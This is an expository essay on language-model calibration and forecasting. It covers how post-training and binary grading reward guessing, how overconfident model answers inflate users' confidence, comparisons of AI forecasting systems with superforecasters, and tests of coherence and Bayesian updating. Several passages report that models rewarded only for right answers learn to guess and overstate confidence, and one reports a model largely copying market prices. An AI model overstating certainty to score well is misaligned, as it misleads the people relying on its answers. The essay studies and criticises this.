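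Post-training can weaken the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Two charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, compare the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers with how often those answers were right. The match was close before reinforcement learning, the stage in which rewards shape the model's answers, and noticeably worse afterwards. The charts cover only one model, which is now old, and they show token probabilities, not the confidence it would state to a user.

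Good calibration doesn't prevent a model from stating falsehoods. A model that has never learned a person's birthday might correctly give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, but if it has to name a date, it will almost certainly be wrong. Kalai and colleagues show that this happens even when the training text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, a calibrated model without post-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", which post-training could teach it to do.

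Many developers instead reward a model for right answers without penalising wrong ones. According to Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, this often makes calibration worse and leads to more wrong answers in subjects outside the training. They had models state a confidence figure with each answer and added a Brier score to the reward:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the model does best by stating the answer's real probability of being right, p. Its expected reward is then p², so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues report that training with this reward improved both accuracy and calibration, which is evidence that the usual reward causes some of the overconfidence.

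### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models create the same incentive. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will rank above an otherwise identical model that says when it doesn't know. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions.

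Their remedy is to tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. "I don't know" scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when the probability of being right, p, is greater than the threshold, t. For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues give it as 2, which doesn't fit their formula.) A model that is 80% likely to be right scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points by answering. At 70%, it loses an average of 0.2 points, so it should say "I don't know" instead.

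The rule would change which strategy scores higher for the invented respondent whose calibration was worked out earlier. That respondent gave 60 answers at 90% confidence, 48 of them right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, 24 of them right. Ordinary grading gives it 72 points for answering everything and 48 if it withholds the 60%-confidence answers. With a threshold of 0.75, each wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering everything scores 72 − 28 × 3 = −12, while withholding those answers scores 48 − 12 × 3 = 12.

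The rule also penalises overconfidence if the threshold falls between the respondent's confidence and its real accuracy. At a threshold of 0.85, the penalty is about 5.7 points. The respondent would still give its 60 confident answers because it believes they are 90% likely to be right, but only 80% of them are right, so it would lose about 20 points overall. However, a single threshold can't detect every error in confidence. A respondent that said 99% instead of 90% would make the same choices and get the same score, whereas a Brier score would show the difference.

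Several school and university exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want developers to add such penalties to the main tests, because a separate test for false answers would have little influence if every other test still rewarded guessing. Their argument shows that guessing is the best strategy under ordinary grading, but it doesn't measure how much of today's overconfidence comes from this grading.

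### How a model's confidence affects people

In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had people answer a question and then revise their answer after seeing a model's answer, either alone or with the model's stated confidence. A control group revised their answers without help. Seeing the model's answer raised accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 points, and showing the model's confidence as well did not significantly improve accuracy. But people's confidence rose more than their accuracy. Their overconfidence, which started at about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points if they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points if they also saw the model's confidence.

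The effect came from people who had been unsure. When they saw the model's answer, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0. When they also saw the model's confidence, the increases were 11.9 and 14.1 points. People who were already confident hardly changed. Answers in which the model was 80% to 90% confident did not improve people's accuracy but made them more overconfident, which suggests that people accepted the model's stated confidence as accurate.

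Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the person does with the answer. Someone taking a quiz gains from being right more often and loses nothing by being too sure. But a person deciding how much money to invest based on the answer may invest too much, and Sun and colleagues show that the loss from overinvesting can outweigh the gain from better answers.

Verbal expressions of confidence can mislead people, as percentages can. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) asked three models to answer questions using phrases such as "I think" or "It's definitely". Across five languages, 15% of the answers GPT-4o gave with strong certainty were wrong, ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the figure was 49%. GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, as Japanese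 speakers do, but this did not make its answers safer to use. Bilingual participants were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on the same answer in English.

### What the results mean for the three views of belief

The hard-easy effect gives the behavioural view some support, since the same scoring method finds it in both models and people. But noise would produce the effect in any system whose confidence follows difficulty imperfectly, including a poor instrument, so finding it in both isn't evidence that models and people form beliefs in the same way. We may learn more about people from this result, because it shows that the effect can arise without a wish to think well of oneself.

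People who look for belief inside a model can point to cases where its stated confidence leaves out information it has. On the Chinese nursing licence exam, *Performance of the Large Language Models* found that GPT-4o gave a high confidence score to 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones, so the score was almost useless for finding errors. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, models generally stated more than 80% confidence whether they were right or wrong, but their token probabilities were significantly more likely to exceed 80% for right answers. This shows that something a model computes can be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states, though token probabilities are still outputs and don't show that the model has an internal representation of truth.

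*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* also measured models' confidence without asking them to state it, using how much more predictable one of two research abstracts was to the model than the other. Both models and human experts were right more often when they were more confident. The study describes both as calibrated, but accuracy that rises with confidence in this way shows discrimination, not calibration, because a difference in predictability isn't a probability of being right.

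The sceptics' best evidence comes from Xu and colleagues, who told models to answer as different characters. The models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman", although their accuracy stayed about the same. The role-play account predicts this, since an expert character would sound surer even if the network had no better information. The finding shows that stated confidence can depend on the assigned character, so a fair comparison should not assign one. It doesn't prove that models have no credences, because a person acting as an expert might do the same.

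Cash and colleagues also write that people can base their confidence on how easily an answer comes to mind, whereas a chatbot presumably has no such experience and must rely on features of the question and its context. This might explain why the chatbots had trouble learning from their own performance. The limit may not be permanent. Liu and colleagues report a study by Cash and Oppenheimer in which GPT-5, unlike GPT-4o, was about as good as people at describing how much weight it had given to different factors in a decision.

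## Whether models forecast as accurately as skilled people

By late 2026, live contests on short-term questions no longer showed a reliable difference in accuracy between the best forecasting systems and skilled human forecasters. The humans had held a clear lead until mid-2025. A forecasting system is one or more language models together with the search, prompts and aggregation built around them. The results are too imprecise to show that people and systems are equally accurate, and they provide little evidence about conditional or long-range questions.

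### Why the future is a good test

Some of the questions in the calibration studies had probably appeared in the models' training data. Forecasting avoids this problem because the answer to a question about next month doesn't exist when developers train the model. It also puts people and models in the same position, since neither can look up the outcome.

Waiting for events takes time, so many researchers use past questions whose outcomes became known only after a model's training data ended. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, explain how the answers can leak into such tests. Estimates of when the training data ended may be wrong, and post-training may add later facts. A model that can search the web may also find a page written or updated after the event. Telling a model to ignore what it knows doesn't help much. The forecasting platform Metaculus cites a study, *Simulated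 Ignorance Fails*, that found a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcome.

A small leak of information about the answers into a system's search results can change the outcome of a comparison. Metaculus reviewed the AIA Forecaster, which scored 0.108 on two past rounds of questions, where lower is better. The median forecast of superforecasters, people selected for a record of unusually accurate forecasts, scored 0.111. The system's developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results, and knowing the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions would produce a lead of 0.003. The developers also ran a live test against prediction markets, but its 64 questions were too few to show which forecast better.

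### How ForecastBench compares people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that uses only questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Every two weeks, it releases 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people have already given the event a probability. One asked whether a person would set foot on Mars by 2030. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated records, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record.

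The human baseline dates from July 2024, when superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions. The superforecasters clearly beat the best model at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo did only about as well as the median forecast of the public.

Models have answered new questions ever since, but the people answered only that one set. A raw Brier score would therefore favour whoever had the easier questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe how the institute corrects for this by subtracting each question's difficulty:

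adjusted score = (1/N) Σ [(fᵢ − oᵢ)² − dᵢ]

Here fᵢ is the forecast for question i, oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and dᵢ is the difficulty. For a market question, dᵢ is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecast of 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of −0.03, which is better than the market's score of zero.

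Dataset questions have no market price, so the researchers estimate their difficulty statistically. They treat each squared error as the sum of one number for the forecaster and another for the question. Models that answered both old and new questions link the two sets, because larger errors on the new questions suggest that those are harder. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, so its comparison with them depended entirely on such models. This works only if those models keep forecasting equally well, but models get worse at forecasting as their training data ages. The institute therefore stops using a model to estimate difficulty about a year after its training data ends.

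The leaderboard adds the average difficulty back to the adjusted score and converts the result to a percentage. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, call this percentage the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

A forecaster who always says 50% gets an index of 50%, and one with perfect foresight gets 100%. In March 2026, the superforecasters' Brier score of 0.086 converted to an index of 70.6%, while the best systems scored 67.9%. The index is not the percentage of questions a forecaster got right.

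The researchers first described the index as a proper scoring rule, but the institute withdrew that claim after a reader objected. For a single question, the index depends on the unsquared distance between forecast and outcome, which rewards overstating one's certainty. This doesn't change the ranking, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index.

### The claim of parity

In October 2025, superforecasters still led ForecastBench with a Brier score of 0.081, where lower is better, while the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. But the public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend in a straight line and expected the best models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

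In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the British startup Cassi AI, divides a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, filters what it finds and has several models make forecasts. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final probability. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

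The institute tested the hypothesis that Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate and obtained a one-sided p-value of 0.41. If they were equally accurate, a gap at least as large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time by chance. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A high p-value doesn't establish that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with very few questions would rarely detect even a large difference. Figures in *The Copier Line* (2026), by Dominus, a pseudonymous forum author who reanalysed the ForecastBench data, give a rough idea of the remaining uncertainty. By August 2026, the outcomes of only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions were known. On market questions, the superforecasters had an adjusted score of −0.0173 and Cassi had −0.0220, each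 with a 95% interval about 0.034 wide. If the errors in the two scores are independent, Cassi could be better by about 0.03 or worse by about 0.02, which would match GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025.

The institute considers the results more consistent with parity between AI systems and skilled forecasters than with a lead for the systems. It doesn't claim to have shown that the two are equally accurate for practical purposes, which would require deciding beforehand how large a difference matters and then collecting enough questions to rule out anything larger. It also warns that the comparison relies on an extrapolation from 2024 that becomes less reliable over time, that rankings may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially.

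### What the human baseline leaves out

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute had compared AI systems that were improving with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but its main objections concern facts about the test that anyone can check.

The superforecasters made their forecasts with the information available in July 2024, and the institute scored those forecasts on later events, so the frozen baseline has not gone out of date. But superforecasters might do better today, particularly with help from AI. Metaculus cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved forecasting accuracy by 24–28%. Developers have also had two years to study the types of dataset question, which were new to the superforecasters.

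A stronger objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised experiments in which teams consistently did better than individuals. Its earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), estimated that about eight people had answered each question, whereas even the company's simplest commissions use at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. The baseline is a median of several people's forecasts, so it already has some of the benefit of averaging, but it lacks the benefit of discussion and probably understates what a good team could do.

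Good Judgment also doubts that market questions test judgement as much as the institute suggests. Two of the institute's examples were whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A system could approach both mainly by collecting statistics, as it would for a dataset question.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market and, by its own account, relied heavily on market prices. The company adds that before the September 2025 cut, its superforecasters put the probability at 100%, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the system's fluctuated below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but a single event can't show whether their certainty was justified. The test also used past decisions, although the Financial Times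 took steps to prevent leakage.

### Copying the market

Good Judgment's most serious question is whether the systems make their own forecasts or repeat the market's. On the main ForecastBench leaderboard, forecasters receive the market price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with these prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median deviation from the price was half a percentage point. Since market prices are usually good forecasts, copying them gives a good score without showing any ability to forecast.

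Dominus measured how much the price helps by using the institute's own test models, which have no search tools and answer the same questions with and without the price. Without the price, their median index was 51.5, barely better than always forecasting 50%. With it, their median was 68.1, still below the 70.9 they would have scored by submitting the price unchanged. The superforecasters had this help too, since they also saw the prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations.

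Copying the market price gives a useful minimum standard, an index of 70.9 on market questions. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi scored 76.6, both well above that standard. Three-quarters of all entries on the leaderboard were at or below it.

Dominus then tested whether each of 527 entries had beaten the market. With so many tests, a few entries would appear to win by luck, so Dominus corrected for the number of tests. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without it, Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 respectively. Dominus thinks these two should be considered separately because others had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who were the human baseline from the start, than for Cassi, which the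 institute had singled out because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard.

The test was also harder than Dominus's description suggests. Dominus writes that no entry reliably beat the price it was shown, but the adjusted scores use the newer price from the day of the deadline. On the 3,175 questions with both prices known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry could therefore improve on the price it was shown and still fail to beat the market in this analysis. Cassi's position well above the line for copying suggests it added something, perhaps its own judgement or only a more recent price it found by searching.

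The market figures also show why we can't compare index values from different months. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed. The index fell because market questions had become harder on average, and the leaderboard adds this average difficulty back to everyone's score.

### Professionals against bots

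A direct contest needs no such adjustment, because everyone answers the same questions at the same time. Metaculus has held six contests between ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform, and the ten best automated systems, or bots. In the spring 2026 contest, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The professionals answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the 99 shared questions couldn't affect which bots it chose.

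Metaculus combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions, and compared the two results. A negative score means the bots did worse. For scale, Metaculus estimated in May 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 differed by about 16 points on a related score.

| Season | Bots' average score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
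| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* reported the spring results in September 2026, and Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reported the summer results in December. The summer score was −0.26, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. Together these imply a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the approximate interval in the table.

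The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so the bots' improvement between them is very unlikely to be luck. The change from spring to summer is far too small to interpret. The summer score is closer to zero, but it is weaker evidence that the bots match the professionals because its interval is wider. Both seasons' results are consistent with the professionals leading by several points. Metaculus says the spring result should not be confused with a tie.

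In spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a wider margin. The bots did worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions and better on numerical ones, but there were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so this may be due to chance.

Nine of the ten professionals finished above every bot in spring, and four did so in summer. Combining the bots' forecasts brought them closer to the professionals, but only when the weak bots were left out. In summer, the median of the ten best bots trailed the professionals by 0.26 points, while a team of all 274 bots trailed by 12.08.

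The professionals in these contests make new forecasts each season, which answers Good Judgment's objection to an old baseline. Its objection about teamwork still applies, because Metaculus forms each "team" by combining separate forecasts. A group that discussed the questions might do better.

### The Metaculus Cup

In September 2026, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup, a public forecasting tournament, according to the Hindustan Times. No AI system had won before. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of systems from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

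Rankings in the Cup depend on participation as well as accuracy, because entrants collect points across many questions and earn more by being close to the truth for longer. Suppose one person earns an average of 20 points on 40 questions and a bot earns an average of 12 on 100. The bot wins by 1,200 points to 800, although the person was better on the questions she answered. Metaculus adds up points to stop entrants from winning through a few lucky answers. But a bot can answer every question and check the news every day with little effort, whereas most people enter in their spare time.

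The effect is visible in the spring 2026 Cup. A simple Metaculus bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, in the top 3%. Only 54 of these people had forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions, and among them the same 33rd place was below the middle. The September winners did far better, so participation alone is unlikely to explain their success. But the people they beat may not have been the best forecasters available, and Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* compares Cup results to exhibition matches. Its author works with Preseen, one of the competing startups, which makes the caution more notable.

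Some developers cite trading profits as evidence that their systems forecast well. FutureSearch's system had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, a prediction market, and a developer at Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. But traders can skip any question where the price looks right, while forecasters in a contest are scored on those questions too. We also hear more about traders who win than about those who lose. Profits like these suggest that a system can find mistakes in market prices, but we can't tell from them how it would compare with skilled people on a fixed set of questions.

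### Conditional and long-range questions

In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post informed by conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, stated that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at traditional questions. The contest results do not fully support this claim. The post is more useful for its discussion of questions where nobody yet knows how far AI forecasters' success extends.

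A conditional question is about how likely one event is if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. Decisions often depend on such questions, as when a government wants to know what effects each policy would have. The institute tested models on them in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand the task. Its experts expected gradual improvement but thought in late 2026 that systems were still worse than the best superforecasters. Cassi disagrees, at least about its own system, and told Astral Codex Ten that it was confident in its conditional forecasts and already sold them to institutions. The institute is preparing a new test.

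Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what causes what. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. A crash would then be more likely given a Democratic victory, even if the victory did nothing to cause it. A system could try to separate causation from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances, including the state of the economy before the vote. The results are hard to score because history happens only once. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved game, change one decision and observe what happens.

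Long-range forecasts cannot be scored yet because the outcomes have not arrived. Karger and colleagues included dataset questions with horizons from one week to ten years in ForecastBench, but in April 2026 Good Judgment noted that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions had resolved, mostly the shortest ones. The Cup covers about four months. Results at these horizons may not hold for longer ones, since even skilled people become less accurate as they forecast further ahead. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that would not as well at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could at 60. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI systems over periods of years.

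According to Astral Codex Ten, leading forecasters, both people and AI systems, have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, which the post counts among their failures. One such miss is weak evidence of bad forecasting, because events with a 5% chance should happen 5% of the time, but repeated misses in the same direction are stronger evidence.

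Some experts reply that these misses are not independent. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and science all fail together, so many of the errors may have a single cause. Others suspect that the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past, works poorly in a field that changes this fast. Telling a system to assume rapid progress hasn't solved the problem. The institute's experts said that the system then raises all its estimates about AI without working out what would follow from rapid progress. Agreement between people and systems about AI progress is weak evidence that their forecasts are right, since both may be making the same mistake.

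The institute has planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with questions that forecasters answer with a range of values instead of a yes or no. Until the results of that round appear, ForecastBench comparisons with people will still rely on human forecasts from 2024.

### Whether the model or the system is being rated

The model alone would have done much worse in most of these tests. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an AI superforecaster is usually an ordinary leading model that a program guides through a long research process. When asked about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, FutureSearch's system started three subordinate agents and read 16 web pages in the first two minutes. It answered 7% after about five minutes.

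Metaculus tried to measure how much the program built around a model adds. In its autumn 2025 tournament, the five best elaborate bots beat a simple bot with the same kind of model by 5 to 11 points per question, equivalent to about nine months of progress in the models themselves. In spring 2026, for the first time, none of the simple bots, which all use one prompt and a news service, reached the top ten. This gap between elaborate and simple bots also explains why forecasts of when models will match skilled people differ. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that models with a standard prompt would pass its professional forecasters by mid-2027, but the best complete systems had almost caught up by spring 2026.

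The generality problem therefore affects both sides of the comparison. GPT-5 alone has a different record from GPT-5 in a team of models, just as a superforecaster working alone has a different record from the median of ten professionals. On the fairest reading of the 2026 contests, the combined forecasts of the best systems were about as accurate as those of professionals on questions that resolved within months, with an uncertainty of several points either way.

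For the behavioural view, this means that the reliable pattern of answers belongs to the forecasting system as a whole. A researcher who attributes the same credences to the underlying model would be wrong about the answers it gives when asked directly. People who look for belief inside the network have a harder problem, because the final probability may be the median of several models' forecasts. A probe could show what one of those models represents, but the probability that was scored may not be represented in any of them.

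Because these systems read the news before they answer, they have some of the contact with the world that Shanahan finds missing in text-only chatbots. But a sceptic can still argue that accurate forecasts don't show belief, since market prices are accurate too, and a price can be 70% even if no trader thinks the chance is 70%.

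## Whether a model's beliefs are consistent and respond correctly to evidence

Researchers can't score a forecast about 2028 until then, but they can already check whether two forecasts contradict each other, in which case at least one must be wrong. They test whether a model's credences are consistent with one another and whether they change by the right amount when the model receives new evidence. Models from 2023 broke the rules of probability in much the same way as people do. The best models of 2026 come close to following those rules when a question supplies the relevant information, but there is less evidence that they do so in open-ended forecasts.

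### Why contradictory credences lose money

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that a bill will pass and 0.5 that it won't. If she bets according to her credences, as Ramsey proposed, she will pay up to £0.60 for a ticket worth £1 if the bill passes and £0.50 for a ticket worth £1 if it fails. A trader who sells her both tickets for £1.10 pays out £1 whether or not the bill passes, and so gains £0.10. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her credences added up to 0.9, the trader would buy both tickets from her for £0.90 and again gain £0.10. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) explains that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that a trader can find such bets if and only if the credences fit no probability distribution.

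The trader's profit doesn't depend on whether the bill passes, so coherence can be checked before the outcome is known. Coherent credences can still be wrong. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of someone who assigns a fair coin a 0.6 chance of heads and a 0.4 chance of tails.

Making credences coherent can still improve their accuracy. Zhu and Griffiths cite a 2010 proof by Leitgeb and Pettigrew that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth. For example, changing credences of 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the average Brier score by 0.0025 whether the bill passes or fails. This gain is small, and learning something about the bill would usually help far more.

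### A pattern of errors shared with people

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 on 24 pairs of events, such as rainy weather and cold weather on a random day in England. They asked for each probability separately and combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. Two of these were:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

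In earlier experiments, people's answers averaged close to zero on the first sum but well above zero on the second. The difference depends on how many terms are added and how many are subtracted. The first sum has two of each, while the second has one more added than subtracted. Sums with two more terms added than subtracted produce errors about twice as large. All four models showed the same pattern.

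A tendency to report moderate probabilities would explain why someone's answers pass one test of coherence and fail another. Suppose her underlying credences are coherent: 0.3 for rain, 0.4 for cold, 0.2 for both, 0.2 for cold without rain, and 0.5 for at least one of rain and cold. She reports each credence p as 0.8p + 0.1, which moves it towards 0.5. The first test adds her answers for rain and cold, then subtracts those for both and for at least one. The result should be zero, and it is: 0.34 + 0.42 − 0.26 − 0.50 = 0, because the added 0.1s cancel. The second test adds her answers for rain and for cold without rain, then subtracts the one for at least one. This should also give zero, but it gives 0.34 + 0.26 − 0.50 = 0.10, because one added 0.1 is left over.

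Psychologists disagree about why people's probability judgments are pulled towards the middle. According to one theory, the cause is random noise in the examples a person calls to mind. According to another, the Bayesian Sampler, people sensibly combine the few examples they call to mind with a prior expectation of moderate probabilities. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the second theory for language models too, but their data fit both. Larger models made smaller errors, though none was fully coherent.

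### Contradictions measured as a trader's profit

The profit from a Dutch book has no natural size, because the trader can double it by doubling the stakes. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore uses Dutch books only as a yes-or-no test. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, wanted a measure of degree. They treated a model's probabilities as the opening prices in a market where prices move as the trader buys, which limits the guaranteed profit. For a claim priced at p and its negation priced at q, the largest guaranteed profit is:

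profit = −2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Prices of 0.6 for a claim and 0.5 for its negation give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Prices of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but they give a profit of nearly 0.06. The first of these prices implies an 11% chance that the claim is false and the second implies a 1% chance, a disagreement that matters more than one between 50% and 60%.

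Researchers applied ten consistency checks to AI forecasts, using questions from forecasting platforms and questions generated from news articles. The checks included comparing the probabilities a model gave to a question and its negation, comparing those it gave to a question and a reworded version, and testing whether P(A) × P(B if A) equalled P(A and B). OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed between 18% and 66% of the time, depending on the check and the source of the questions. It failed the negation check 58% of the time on platform questions and 52% on news questions.

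Models that contradicted themselves less also tended to forecast better. In the conditional probability check, the size of the contradictions correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the platform questions and 0.71 on the news questions. The negation check predicted forecasting accuracy much less reliably, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. Some of the relationship arises because more capable models are both more consistent and better at forecasting.

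Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a small model's forecasts by adjusting them to reduce contradictions. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Training a model only to pass such checks might not improve its forecasts, since always answering 50% passes several of them, including the negation check.

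### Consistency in the models of 2026

*Dutch Books for Language Models*, from September 2026, still found incoherence in models' forecasts to be "common and often sizable". A month later, Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, reported better results on a narrower task. In one question, three news sources with different track records disagree about whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. The probability of closure must equal the average of its values in these two cases, weighted by how likely each case is. The correct figures are:

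0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Here 0.258 is the chance that the Gazette is careful, and 0.114 is the chance of closure if it is careful. Potash asked for each number in a separate conversation, so a model couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. On average, direct answers differed from the model's own weighted average by 1.5 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5.

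Five other models were less coherent, though not all the differences were statistically clear. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to test whether contradictions were stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 had equally large gaps on average. GLM's gaps mostly varied around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers would remove much of the problem. But many of Gemini's gaps persisted across wordings, so asking again would not remove them. Reasoning longer about the same question did not measurably change any model's coherence.

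A contradiction can also be a sign that an answer is unreliable. Within each model, answers with a large gap between the direct answer and the weighted average were 2.2 to 4.8 times as far from the correct probability as answers with a small gap. This is partly arithmetic, because if two estimates of the same probability differ, at least one must be wrong. The gap doesn't show which one. The direct answer was usually worse for Gemini, while the weighted average was usually worse for Claude Haiku 5.5.

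Potash compared the models on only 95 items and tested no people. All the models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler questions that stated every probability, which are essentially calculations. The gaps were largest when the question used words such as "usually" instead of numbers and several claims had to be true together. Ordinary forecasting questions provide even less to calculate with, which may be why *Dutch Books for Language Models* found more incoherence.

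### How much evidence should change a credence

A respondent can be coherent at every moment and still ignore all evidence. Bayes' rule describes how credences should change:

P(claim, given the evidence) = P(evidence if true) × P(claim) / P(evidence)

Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a credence of 0.3, and 30 of them are true. A certain kind of evidence turns up for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so it is four times as likely if a claim is true. It will turn up for 24 of the 30 true claims and 14 of the 70 false ones. Of the 38 claims with this evidence, 24 are true, so the model's credence in each should rise from 0.3 to 24/38, or about 0.63.

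In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models without post-training change their probabilities as the theorem requires. For example, they measured how likely a model was to continue "My favourite author is" with "Jane Austen" or "William Shakespeare", before and after adding "I prefer reading social observers". To calculate how far this evidence should have shifted the model's preference between the two writers, they used the probability it gave the added sentence after each writer's name.

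The models' credences changed in the right direction between 64% and 76% of the time. Larger models generally did better, and the largest had about 15 billion parameters. But every model's credences changed too little. Measured in log odds, the changes grew only 0.30 to 0.48 times as fast as Bayes' rule required. In the example, a response that weak would raise a credence of 0.3 to between 0.39 and 0.45, when it should reach 0.63. The credences were token probabilities, so the weak response may partly reflect how unlikely the added sentences were as text.

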